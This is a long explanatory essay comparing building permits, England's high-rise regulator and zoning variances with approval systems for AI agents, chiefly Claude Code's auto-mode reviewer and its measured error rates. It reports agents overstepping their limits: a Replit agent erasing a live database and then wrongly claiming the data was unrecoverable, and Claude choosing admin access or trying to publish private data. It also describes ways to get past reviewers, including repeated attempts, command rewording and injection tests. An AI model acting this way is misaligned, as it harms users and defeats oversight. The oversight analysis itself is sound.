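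England's Building Safety Regulator has met both problems. Some applicants' computer models showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits, which reviewers could see before construction began. Officials also visited a building with the London Fire Brigade and found serious fire safety failings, though the person responsible considered it ready for sign-off. The regulator had taken over a group of such projects from private inspection firms without the firms' records, so some of those failings may have been in the design too.

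### Too few reviewers for England's high-rise buildings

The regulator exists because of the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in 2017. According to the speech in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the public inquiry found that builders could often choose their regulator, which gave regulators a commercial reason to be lenient. Since October 2023, a developer has needed the new regulator's approval, at a stage called gateway 2, before starting work on a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Gateway 3 comes at the end, before anyone moves in.

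*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees in writing to wait longer. The regulator must approve the work unless the application has one of the listed faults, such as missing documents, too little detail or a breach of the building regulations. A late decision doesn't let the builder start work, although it would under prior approval for an office conversion.

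Decisions were often very late. In September 2025 two officials explained the delays to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). They were rejecting 40% of applications at the first check, which only establishes whether the required documents are there, and another 30% after a full assessment. One applicant had written that the building complied with the regulations and that this was all the regulator needed to know.

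The regulator's own process was also slow. Each assessment needed a team from three or four organisations, and assembling one took six weeks, half the legal time limit for assessing a new building. Only 600 building inspectors were qualified to work on high-rise buildings. Parry (2025) reports in *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* that some applicants waited more than 40 weeks. Among 91 older applications for new buildings, the building inspector was the most common obstacle, holding up 27, while the applicant was holding up 11, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025).

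The regulator hired its own inspectors and engineers and, from August 2025, put them in a single unit for new buildings. It began sending other cases to engineering firms in batches, let less senior inspectors handle small works, and had staff phone designers with questions. It also made more use of approval with requirements, which lets a builder start work but not go past a specified point until the regulator has approved a missing plan. The government added £70 million to address the staff shortage.

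Approval rates rose and waiting times fell. The 2025 figures for new buildings come from Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), and the others from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

| | Legal limit | In 2025 | 12 weeks to November 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rise buildings | 12 weeks | 39% approved, median 43 weeks (August) | 95% approved, median 20 weeks |
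| Cladding and other external repairs | 8 weeks | 32% approved, 44 weeks (November) | 93% approved, median 32 weeks |

The regulator still misses the legal limits by a wide margin. In October 2025 it reported that the new unit was meeting the 12-week limit, but the unit had made only six final decisions by then. Quick cases finish first, so the early results of any new review process tend to make it look faster than it is.

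The approval rates also leave out applications that the regulator returned as invalid or that applicants withdrew. FIS (2026), a trade body, counted 300 of these between May and August 2026, alongside 340 decisions. The published approval rate was 82%, but only about 44% of all 640 applications ended in approval. Some of the rest were presumably corrected, resubmitted and approved later. The rise in the published rate could reflect better applications, earlier rejection of bad ones or more lenient reviewers, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the totals alone.

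Delaying work that would remove a hazard leaves people exposed to it. Residents, for example, have to live behind dangerous cladding while they wait for approval to replace it. Minor work takes up the same reviewers' time. In the autumn of 2026 the regulator had 1,116 internal refurbishments in progress, compared with 183 new buildings and conversions. The Lords committee wanted work that was less critical to safety removed from the process or put through a simpler one.

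Gateway 2 has clearly stopped some bad designs, but no new building approved there has yet reached gateway 3, so nobody can compare the approved plans with finished towers.

### A permit for every code change

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a permit check for the AI agents that write code for Zabriskie, an app where friends talk about live music. Each proposed change had to come with a file that stated its scope, classified its risk and pointed to proof that it worked, usually passing tests. Software read the file before the change could be merged into the main code. The agents often failed to comply, and Meiklejohn spent about three weeks patching the check.

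The app later went down even though the agents had complied with the permit check. A change that added a heart animation for favourited chat comments also put a few lines of code in the wrong place in a component that wraps nearly every page. Pages showed the usual loading symbol, then went blank once their content arrived. The tests passed because they checked the page only while it was loading. The permit file was in order and the proof file pointed to real tests, but none of those tests checked whether the finished page appeared.

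The outage came during a concert, when people were using the live chat. The normal way to undo a change was to propose another one, so even an emergency fix needed its own permit and a fresh run of the tests. Meiklejohn couldn't wait ten minutes, so he bypassed the check and restored an earlier version directly through the company that hosts the app.

In building terms, the project had a plan review, but its inspection came too early. The permit file described the work, much as drawings do, and the tests checked the page before the part that failed was in place. Meiklejohn's repair included a new test that rejects a change if a page produces an error the code doesn't handle, which would catch this fault and others like it. A broader inspection would open the main pages after each release, as a user would, and restore the previous version if any of them came up blank.

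This is one developer's account of one project. It gives no count of the bad changes the permit check stopped, and no comparison with a similar project that had no check. Meiklejohn was also the only reviewer, and admits approving fixes to the check, mostly written by Claude, because they felt like progress. A second reviewer might have asked earlier what the tests proved.

### Repairs that can't wait

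Building law has long allowed urgent work to start before a permit is granted. Under the International Building Code, an owner who has to replace or repair equipment in an emergency may do the work first and apply for the permit on the next business day. The English regulations for high-rise buildings have a similar exception for repairs urgently needed for people's health or safety. The owner must tell the regulator what the work is and why it is urgent as soon as reasonably practicable after starting, and must apply for a certificate afterwards. The exception probably doesn't cover most cladding work, because work that takes months to plan leaves time to apply.

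UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling AI agents, recommends an emergency route with stricter identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards. Meiklejohn's route through the hosting company worked because a person with the right login happened to be watching. An agent would need a route designed in advance.

It seems sensible to limit that route to actions that stop or reverse harm. Restoring the last working version of an app is a good candidate because that version has already run, although it can fail if the database has changed since. The purchasing agent could be allowed to hold a payment at midnight if it notices the firm is about to pay an invoice twice. It should not be allowed to make a payment because an email calls it urgent, since fraudsters send such emails too. The owner could review every use of the emergency route the next morning.

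### Approving one exact payment

The UT Austin lecture recommends a much narrower approval than a building permit: a person approves one exact action in one exact state of the world. For the purchasing agent's $3,200 deposit, it would work like this:

1. The agent prepares a record of the payment without making it. The record gives the supplier, the bank account, the sum and the quote. It also lists conditions that must still hold, such as that the supplier's bank details are unchanged and that nobody has already paid this deposit.
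2. Software computes a digest of the record, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one digit of the account number would produce a different digest.
3. The owner reads the record and approves it. The approval contains the digest, the owner's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a code that works only once.
4. Immediately before paying, the software checks that the digest still matches, the time hasn't run out, the code is unused and the conditions still hold.
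5. After paying, it stores a receipt with the approval, the results of the checks and the bank's reference number. Someone can then compare the receipt with the bank statement.

Suppose the owner approves the deposit at 10:00. At 10:05 an email arrives with new bank details for the supplier, and an assistant enters them in the firm's records. If the owner had approved only "pay the supplier $3,200", the software might look up the account at 10:06 and send the money to the new one. An exact approval would stop the payment whichever account the agent used. Putting the new account in the payment record would change the digest, so the software would reject the payment. Keeping the old account would fail the condition that the bank details are unchanged.

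Stopping is right whether or not the email is genuine. If it is a fraud, the firm keeps its money, and if the supplier has moved banks, the old account may be closed. The owner can phone the supplier on a known number and then approve a new record. If the owner doesn't answer, nothing happens, because the lecture rules out treating an absent person as having agreed.

However, exact approval doesn't catch false details that are already in the record when the owner approves it. If the false bank details had arrived at 9:55, the record would have contained the fraudster's account from the start, and every later check would have passed. The method ensures that the agent does what the owner approved, so it helps only if the owner reads the record and can tell whether the account is right.

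The receipt matters because an agent's own report may be wrong. The lecture's example is a coding agent on the software platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. A bank's reference number doesn't depend on the agent's account, though it can't show that the supplier will deliver.

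*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with changes to what the agent may do rather than changes to the payment. The system gives the agent's current authority a version number. In Shajari's example, the system authorises a trading order under version 41 and places it in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, and the software rejects the old order when it reaches the front of the queue. Similarly, if the owner lowered the deposit limit to $2,000 at 10:05, the $3,200 approval would no longer be valid, even though the payment record hadn't changed.

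Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The protection also depends on the last system in the chain. If the bank can't check the version and move the money in a single step, the authority could still change between the check and the transfer.

An approval can also cover too much detail. Developers could once change critical features of a tower after work had begun, and the Lords committee thought the new regulator had overcorrected by demanding the full design at the start. It welcomed plans to let construction begin before the design of features that don't affect safety is complete. Approval of the deposit should fix the account, the sum and the goods. If a new delivery time or a corrected typing error in the quote also cancelled the approval, the owner would have to keep approving the same payment.

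### Certificates for agents and for buildings

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate for the agent as a whole. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, the agent asks the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

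To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written case, with evidence, that it stays at or below the stated level. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and their agents could then read the certificate. This step resembles a certificate of occupancy because someone other than the builder examines the finished product, not just the plans.

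Both certificates also apply to a particular use. An owner who turns a warehouse into flats needs a new certificate of occupancy even if the structure doesn't change. Feng and colleagues would require renewal when an agent gets a new tool or moves to a new setting, such as from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

But a certificate of occupancy means that an inspector found the building fit to use, whereas an autonomy certificate records only how much the agent involves its user. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as an agent that needs none. A purchasing agent certified at the approver level would ask before paying the deposit, but the owner couldn't learn from the certificate whether the bank account was right.

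The proposed test has a weakness too, because it mixes up restraint and competence. Testers would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add increasing help from a user until it succeeded often enough, and the amount of help would determine its level. An agent that never asks before acting but does the work badly could need a lot of help to pass, and so get a low autonomy rating. To catch this, testers would also have to record what the agent did without asking in the rounds it failed. Unlike a building, an agent might also behave differently during an inspection.

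A certifier could easily end up with a queue like the one in England. Developers change their agents' models, instructions and tools far more often than owners convert warehouses, and each change could invalidate a certificate. If certification took 20 weeks, many agents would have changed before their certificates arrived. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and size is a poor guide. One line of configuration might let the purchasing agent open credit accounts, and that change should get the full review.

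## Claude Code: from asking before each action to an automatic reviewer

England's building regulator could hire more inspectors when applications piled up, but a coding agent's user is usually its only human reviewer, and the agent may ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Claude Code originally left nearly all of those decisions to its user. In 2026 Anthropic moved most of them to an automatic reviewer, and has published measurements of how well people and the reviewer each make these decisions.

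### How the default changed

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue set in within weeks, as people who saw more prompts paid less attention to each one. Anthropic first added a sandbox in which Claude could work mostly without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often partway through a task. This kind of oversight is closer to inspecting a building site than to reviewing plans, and it works only if the user notices that something is going wrong.

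In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered it to Team customers as a safer alternative to skipping all permission prompts, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

Auto mode became the default on August 14 for new sessions on the Team plan and the main individual plans, Pro and Max (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch (Anthropic, 2026). Large companies and developers who pay by usage still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

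Version 2.1.283, which was out by late September according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), extended the default to them too. As of December 2026, Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor. But organisations with Anthropic's set-up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode, where Claude asks before most actions. Unattended runs started by a script also start in manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt in those runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

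### The order of decision

Anthropic describes a fixed order for deciding on each action in auto mode, with a few special cases left out here:

1. Claude Code checks the user's permission rules, and a match usually settles the matter. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost anything, such as one that permits every Python command, because a Python program can do nearly everything a user can.
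2. If no rule matches, Claude may read files and edit those in the project folder without review, except in certain protected locations. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files, so they can inspect these edits later and undo them.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, including most commands, web requests and actions through connected services.

Edits inside the project are therefore much like building by right. A user who wants to approve certain actions personally can write a rule that requires a prompt, and the reviewer can't override it. But such a rule matches the command as written, so a rule about commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared copy of the project, misses the same command with an option inserted between the two words. The reviewer is supposed to judge what a command would do. If Claude writes a program and then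 runs it, the reviewer considers what the program does, even if its name sounds harmless.

The reviewer's own rules are in plain English, unlike the formal rules in Progent. Anthropic ranks them in four levels:

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Stops the action whatever the user has said | Sending private code to an outside site |
| Soft block | Stops the action unless one of the next two levels applies | Force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project |
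| Exception | Lifts a soft block for a routine, harmless action | Installing software that the project already lists |
| Explicit instruction | Lifts a soft block for the exact action the user described | "Force-push this branch" |

An explicit instruction from the user works somewhat like a variance, an exception that Claude Code's ordinary deny rules don't allow. Unlike a landowner seeking a variance, the user doesn't have to show hardship or give any reason.

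An administrator can add rules for a whole company, and individual developers can't delete them. But a developer's own exception can override the company's soft block. A company that wants a limit nobody can override has to put it in the permission rules, which Claude Code checks before the reviewer runs.

### How the reviewer decides what the user authorised

The reviewer sees the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't see Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents mainly to keep out hidden instructions from attackers. As a result, the reviewer lacks some facts. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the reviewer can't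 tell whether Claude looked up the name or invented it.

In one incident from Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a code project. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Under auto mode, the listing would go ahead, but the reviewer would block the deletion because it is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user then named the branches and asked Claude to delete them from the server, the reviewer could allow it.

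Permission for a narrow action doesn't cover a broader one. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the reviewer blocked it.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit in a later message, even if Claude concludes that the reason for it has passed. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation. Unlike a condition on a building permit, the limit can disappear when the record gets long, because Claude Code summarises long conversations to save space.

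### Hard blocks and the return to a person

The built-in hard block covers sending code, secrets or other private data outside the places the user trusts. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer refused, and the user was asked what to do next.

The block is absolute for Claude in auto mode, but a user who wants to publish the report can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users can also replace the list of hard blocks in their settings, which removes the built-in rule if the new list omits it.

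After a block, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. Anthropic says that since October 30, Claude Code has rejected that approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if only because the window is too short.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

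The limit matters because an agent that can keep trying may eventually get a harmful action past the reviewer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer that blocks a deletion once will probably block a reworded version too. Anthropic also instructs Claude to look for a safer approach after a block rather than a way around it.

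If the reviewer fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action or, in some set-ups, asks the user. In England, by contrast, a council's silence on prior approval can count as approval.

### What people do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive person would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. English councils also grant most planning applications, and few people would take that as proof that planners don't read them.

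Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they do push back when they have something substantial to consider. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, while a prompt to run a test gives them little to have an opinion about. The difference in rejection rates is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't show how much of it there is.

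A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had either tried that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about at least one kind of command. Many users were evidently avoiding the review that the old default was meant to provide.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research firm. They did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

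The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Both allowed 110 commands.

Testers might have looked harder if their own files had been at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study mostly tested attention. It provides less evidence about whether people or the reviewer would do better with a command that is harmful only in a particular company's systems.

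Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who approved prompts quickly from the start.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's March tests used real work by its own employees. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the employee authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

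These figures reflect a choice about which mistakes to accept. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reconsiders it with written reasoning. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of overreaching ones. The second look removed most of the wrong blocks but let more overreaching actions through.

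In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it didn't cover. In one case, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

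The current rules require the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

The same test would work for the small firm's purchasing agent, though this is an inference. Suppose the owner writes, "Get the packaging sorted by Friday", and the agent finds a new supplier that wants the $3,200 deposit. The message gives the agent a goal and a deadline, but it doesn't authorise the payment, and neither does the owner's approval last week of a $900 deposit to another supplier. "Pay the new box supplier its $3,200 deposit" would authorise it, because it names the payee and the sum.

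Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, an action the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

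This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each call by hand when working on live systems. If many users do that, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because the work is more dangerous. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 9.6 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

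Apollo Research, an outside tester, also tried to get past the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the reviewer to known attacks.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks hidden in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the reviewer switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was little left for the reviewer to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer,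 which OpenAI has since updated.

Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test, and the software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem was solved. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed dangerous actions far more often than in Anthropic's own data, which came from a different kind of work.

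The number of blocks isn't much evidence of accuracy either. Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck treats as a sign that the reviewer is useful. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out which were dangerous.

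### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a kind of action depends on more than how many dangerous ones the check catches. Let *p* be the chance that an action would do harm, *d* the share of harmful actions the check catches and *H* the harm each would do. Let *c* be the cost of checking one action, *f* the share of harmless actions the check wrongly blocks and *B* the cost of each wrong block. The check pays for itself when:

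*p* · *d* · *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

The left side is the average harm the check prevents per action. The right side is the burden of checking plus the average burden of wrong blocks.

Take 10,000 actions that would each have produced a permission prompt, and suppose ten of them are dangerous, so *p* is 0.001.

| | Person answering prompts | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 1.4 | 8.9 |
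| Dangerous actions missed | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Unknown | About 40 |

The shares caught come from the experiment with paid testers, while the 40 wrong blocks are based on the 0.4% rate measured on Anthropic employees' work. With the 17% miss rate from the employees' sessions, the reviewer would miss 1.7 dangerous actions instead of 1.1. Users refuse about 3% of prompts, but nobody has reported how many of those refusals were mistakes.

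Suppose a person spends ten seconds on each prompt and their time is worth $60 an hour. Each check then costs about 17 cents, and the whole set takes 28 hours. Even if the person never refuses a harmless action, the checks are worth their cost only if each dangerous action would do more than about $1,200 of damage. If the automatic reviewer costs one cent per check and each wrong block wastes 50 cents, it is worth using once each dangerous action would do more than about $13 of damage. These prices are invented, but the reviewer would have to cost far more before the human checks became the better value.

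Asking the person to check everything the reviewer has allowed would catch few more dangerous actions. In the experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers had stopped only six of them, or about 5%. At that rate, a second check of the 10,000 actions would catch about 0.06 of the 1.1 dangerous ones that remain. The check would take 28 hours, which would be worthwhile only if each dangerous action would do at least about $29,000 of damage.

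The result changes when someone carefully checks only a small group of risky actions. Suppose one in 50 commands on a live customer database would do harm, and a careful engineer catches 90% of those by spending two minutes, worth $2, on each command. The review is worth its cost if each harmful command would do more than about $111 in damage, and a mistake in a customer database easily could. Checking only these commands also gives the engineer far fewer prompts to get tired of.

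Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Some of its customers limit what Claude can send to other people without their approval. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

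Those two have included other people's interests in *H*. A user can apply the formula without doing so, and one who counts only their own losses will check too little.

### What planning systems have that Claude Code lacks

Auto mode's structure looks much like a zoning code's. It sorts actions into classes, lets ordinary ones go ahead by right, allows narrow exceptions and gives reasons for refusal. A zoning board decides between an owner and the neighbours, whereas Claude Code's reviewer mostly protects users from their own agent's mistakes, so it makes sense that the user's consent can lift a block when only the user would be harmed.

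Some of the default blocks protect people other than the user. One stops Claude from making changes on a shared group of computers that would affect colleagues' computing jobs, and another stops it from deleting shared resources it didn't create. Where these are soft blocks, users can lift them by naming the exact action, without their colleagues' consent. Claude Code notifies the user about a block, but it has no procedure for telling the colleagues who would be affected. By contrast, New York's 1916 rules sometimes required the neighbours' consent for a new garage.

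There is no independent appeal either. Claude can challenge a refusal only by asking the user, who can approve a retry. This is like letting an owner who was refused planning permission overrule the refusal. The colleague has nobody to appeal to within Claude Code, and might not discover the loss until the next morning. Users can report a wrong block to Anthropic, but Anthropic wrote the rule, and the report doesn't settle the case.

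The reviewer's reasons for blocking an action are briefer than a zoning board's findings. In most sessions Claude receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", though the user can look up the full wording. Approved actions come with even less explanation, because in the March design most passed the quick check, which gives no reasoning. If an approved action does harm, the conversation will show which command ran but not why the reviewer treated it as authorised by the user.

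Anthropic can also change the default rules in a software update, without the hearing that a zoning amendment needs. In March, the default rules blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, which could bypass a colleague's review. By November, they allowed these pushes, although the reviewer still checked their contents. A team that relied on the old block would have had to notice the change and write its own rule.

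The team can at least read the rules, since one command prints the full default list. Michael and Roesner found little transparency in the automatic reviewers of the commercial agents they tested, but they didn't test Claude Code.

A company could fill part of this gap by borrowing from land-use practice, though Anthropic doesn't propose this. When a user lifts a block that protects a shared resource, software could tell the resource's owner and wait ten minutes before running the action. The owner could stop it during that time, so someone other than the user would decide whether it went ahead. Most coding work never touches a shared resource, so the delay would be rare.

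## Zoning variances: how exceptions are justified, recorded and appealed

A landowner who wants an exception to a zoning rule has to prove hardship to a board at a public hearing, unlike a Claude Code user who lifts a block. In many states the board then has to explain its decision in writing. Two researchers who read one board's files found that the board mostly ignored this procedure.

### What "unnecessary hardship" came to mean

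The variance is older than zoning. *A Survey of Experience with Zoning Variances* (Owens and Brueggemann, 2004) traces it to New York City's 1862 building code, which let officials vary the rules in special cases. The city's 1916 zoning resolution included a similar power. The resolution was only about seven pages long for a city of more than five million people, so it was bound to fit some plots badly. Variances also protected zoning from the courts. If the rules left an owner with no reasonable use of the land, the owner might sue, and a judge might then strike down far more than one rule.

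Under the 1926 model act, a variance must respond to special conditions, must not be contrary to the public interest and must keep to the spirit of the ordinance. The act doesn't say what makes a hardship "unnecessary", and courts have been working that out ever since. Its drafters at the Department of Commerce left out definitions because they thought everyone understood the terms and that definitions were "generally a source of danger".

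According to Owens and Brueggemann, most courts agree that a lower profit is not a hardship, and that the difficulty must come from the zoning rule and the land itself, such as a steep slope, not the owner's personal situation. In 1952 a Maryland court held that an elderly owner's wish for a more convenient downstairs bedroom did not justify building too close to the boundary. Some later decisions are more generous to disabled people. In 2000 a Maryland court upheld a variance for a brick path that let an owner's daughter reach a creek in her wheelchair, under an ordinance that required reasonable accommodation.

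The hardship must also be peculiar to the property. If every plot on the street has the same slope, the council should change the rule for the whole street.

### New York's two tests

New York's Town Law treats a forbidden use differently from a forbidden size or position. Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Zoning board of appeals*, a use variance allows a purpose that the zoning prohibits, such as a dental surgery in a district of houses. An area variance allows a departure from the physical requirements, such as a porch two feet too close to the street. The tests for each appear in the New York State Senate's *Permitted action by board of appeals*:

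| | Use variance | Area variance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | Has the owner proved unnecessary hardship? | Does the benefit to the owner outweigh the harm to the neighbourhood? |
| Money | Financial evidence must show that no permitted use would bring a reasonable return | The owner doesn't have to show a loss |
| Special to this property | Required | Not on the list of factors |
| Effect on the area | Must not alter its essential character | The board weighs any harm to neighbours or the environment |
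| Other ways to get the benefit | The owner must rule out every permitted use | The board considers whether a feasible one exists |
| Size of the departure | Not a separate condition | The board considers whether it is substantial |
| Self-created difficulty | Rules out the variance | Counts against the owner but need not be decisive |

The owner who wants the dental surgery has to meet every condition in the middle column. If the district permits houses, schools and plant nurseries, the owner needs figures to show that the property would not bring a reasonable return as any of them. The owner with the porch can still get a variance if several factors weigh against it.

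New York's courts drew this distinction between use and area variances in the 1950s, reasoning that a change in dimensions usually threatens neighbours less. A house with a deeper porch is still used as a house, but converting it to a surgery brings patients and parked cars all day. A use variance also comes close to rezoning a single plot, which is a decision for elected representatives. The distinction is rough, since a wall built almost on the boundary could bother a neighbour more than an accountant working in a spare room. Not every state keeps it. In 2009, New Hampshire's legislature set out to end a separate hardship standard for area variances that the state's supreme court had created five years earlier, according to *Evolution of the Hardship Standard*.

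Under both New York tests, any variance the board grants must be the minimum it considers necessary and adequate. If an owner could build a usable room seven feet from the boundary, the board shouldn't approve one five feet from it. The hardship justifies treating this owner differently from the neighbours only as far as is needed to relieve it.

### One application, from refusal to court

Suppose a homeowner in a New York town wants to add a room five feet from the side boundary, where the rule requires ten. Rock covers the rest of the plot. The town's zoning officer has no power to grant an exception and refuses the permit. Under the Town Law, as FindLaw prints it, the officer must file the refusal within five business days, and the owner then has 60 days to appeal to the board. The board publishes a notice in a newspaper at least five days before the hearing, at the owner's expense.

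At the hearing, the owner presents a survey of the rock and a builder's estimate for blasting it away. The neighbour says the room would darken a kitchen. A board member asks whether the room could be narrower, and the owner's architect concedes that it would work at seven feet from the boundary.

The board has 62 days after the hearing to decide, unless it and the owner agree to extend the deadline. A five-member board needs three votes in favour, even if two members are absent. If it doesn't reach a majority in time, the appeal fails. Under prior approval in England, by contrast, the applicant can go ahead if the authority doesn't decide in time.

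This board allows the room at seven feet, on the condition that it has only one storey, to protect the kitchen's light. Under the New York State Senate's text, conditions must relate directly to the proposed use of the property and serve to reduce the variance's effect on the neighbourhood, so the board couldn't make the owner pay for a playground across town.

The decision goes on public file within five business days, and the neighbour can challenge it in court. The 1926 model act went further and let any taxpayer petition a court against a board's decision. It also required public minutes showing how each member had voted.

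Neighbours can go to the board if an official wrongly approves something. An outsider's 60 days to object start when that person knew, or should have known, about the official's action, according to training slides from the New York Department of State (2023). Otherwise the time might run out before a neighbour could have found out.

### Findings that connect evidence to decision

In 1970 Los Angeles County's planning commission granted a variance for 93 mobile homes on 28 acres of Topanga Canyon, where the zoning required at least an acre for each house. A group of local taxpayers and landowners objected and lost before the county's board of supervisors and two courts. The California Supreme Court then ruled unanimously in the group's favour. Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Topanga Assn. for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974) changed what a California board must put in writing.

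State law allowed a variance only if special circumstances deprived the land of privileges that nearby land in the same zone enjoyed. In its report, the commission discussed the 28 acres at length. The ground was steep and expensive to level, and a planned road would need an embankment 78 feet high. The mobile homes would help meet a demand for cheap housing, and the site might serve as a firebreak.

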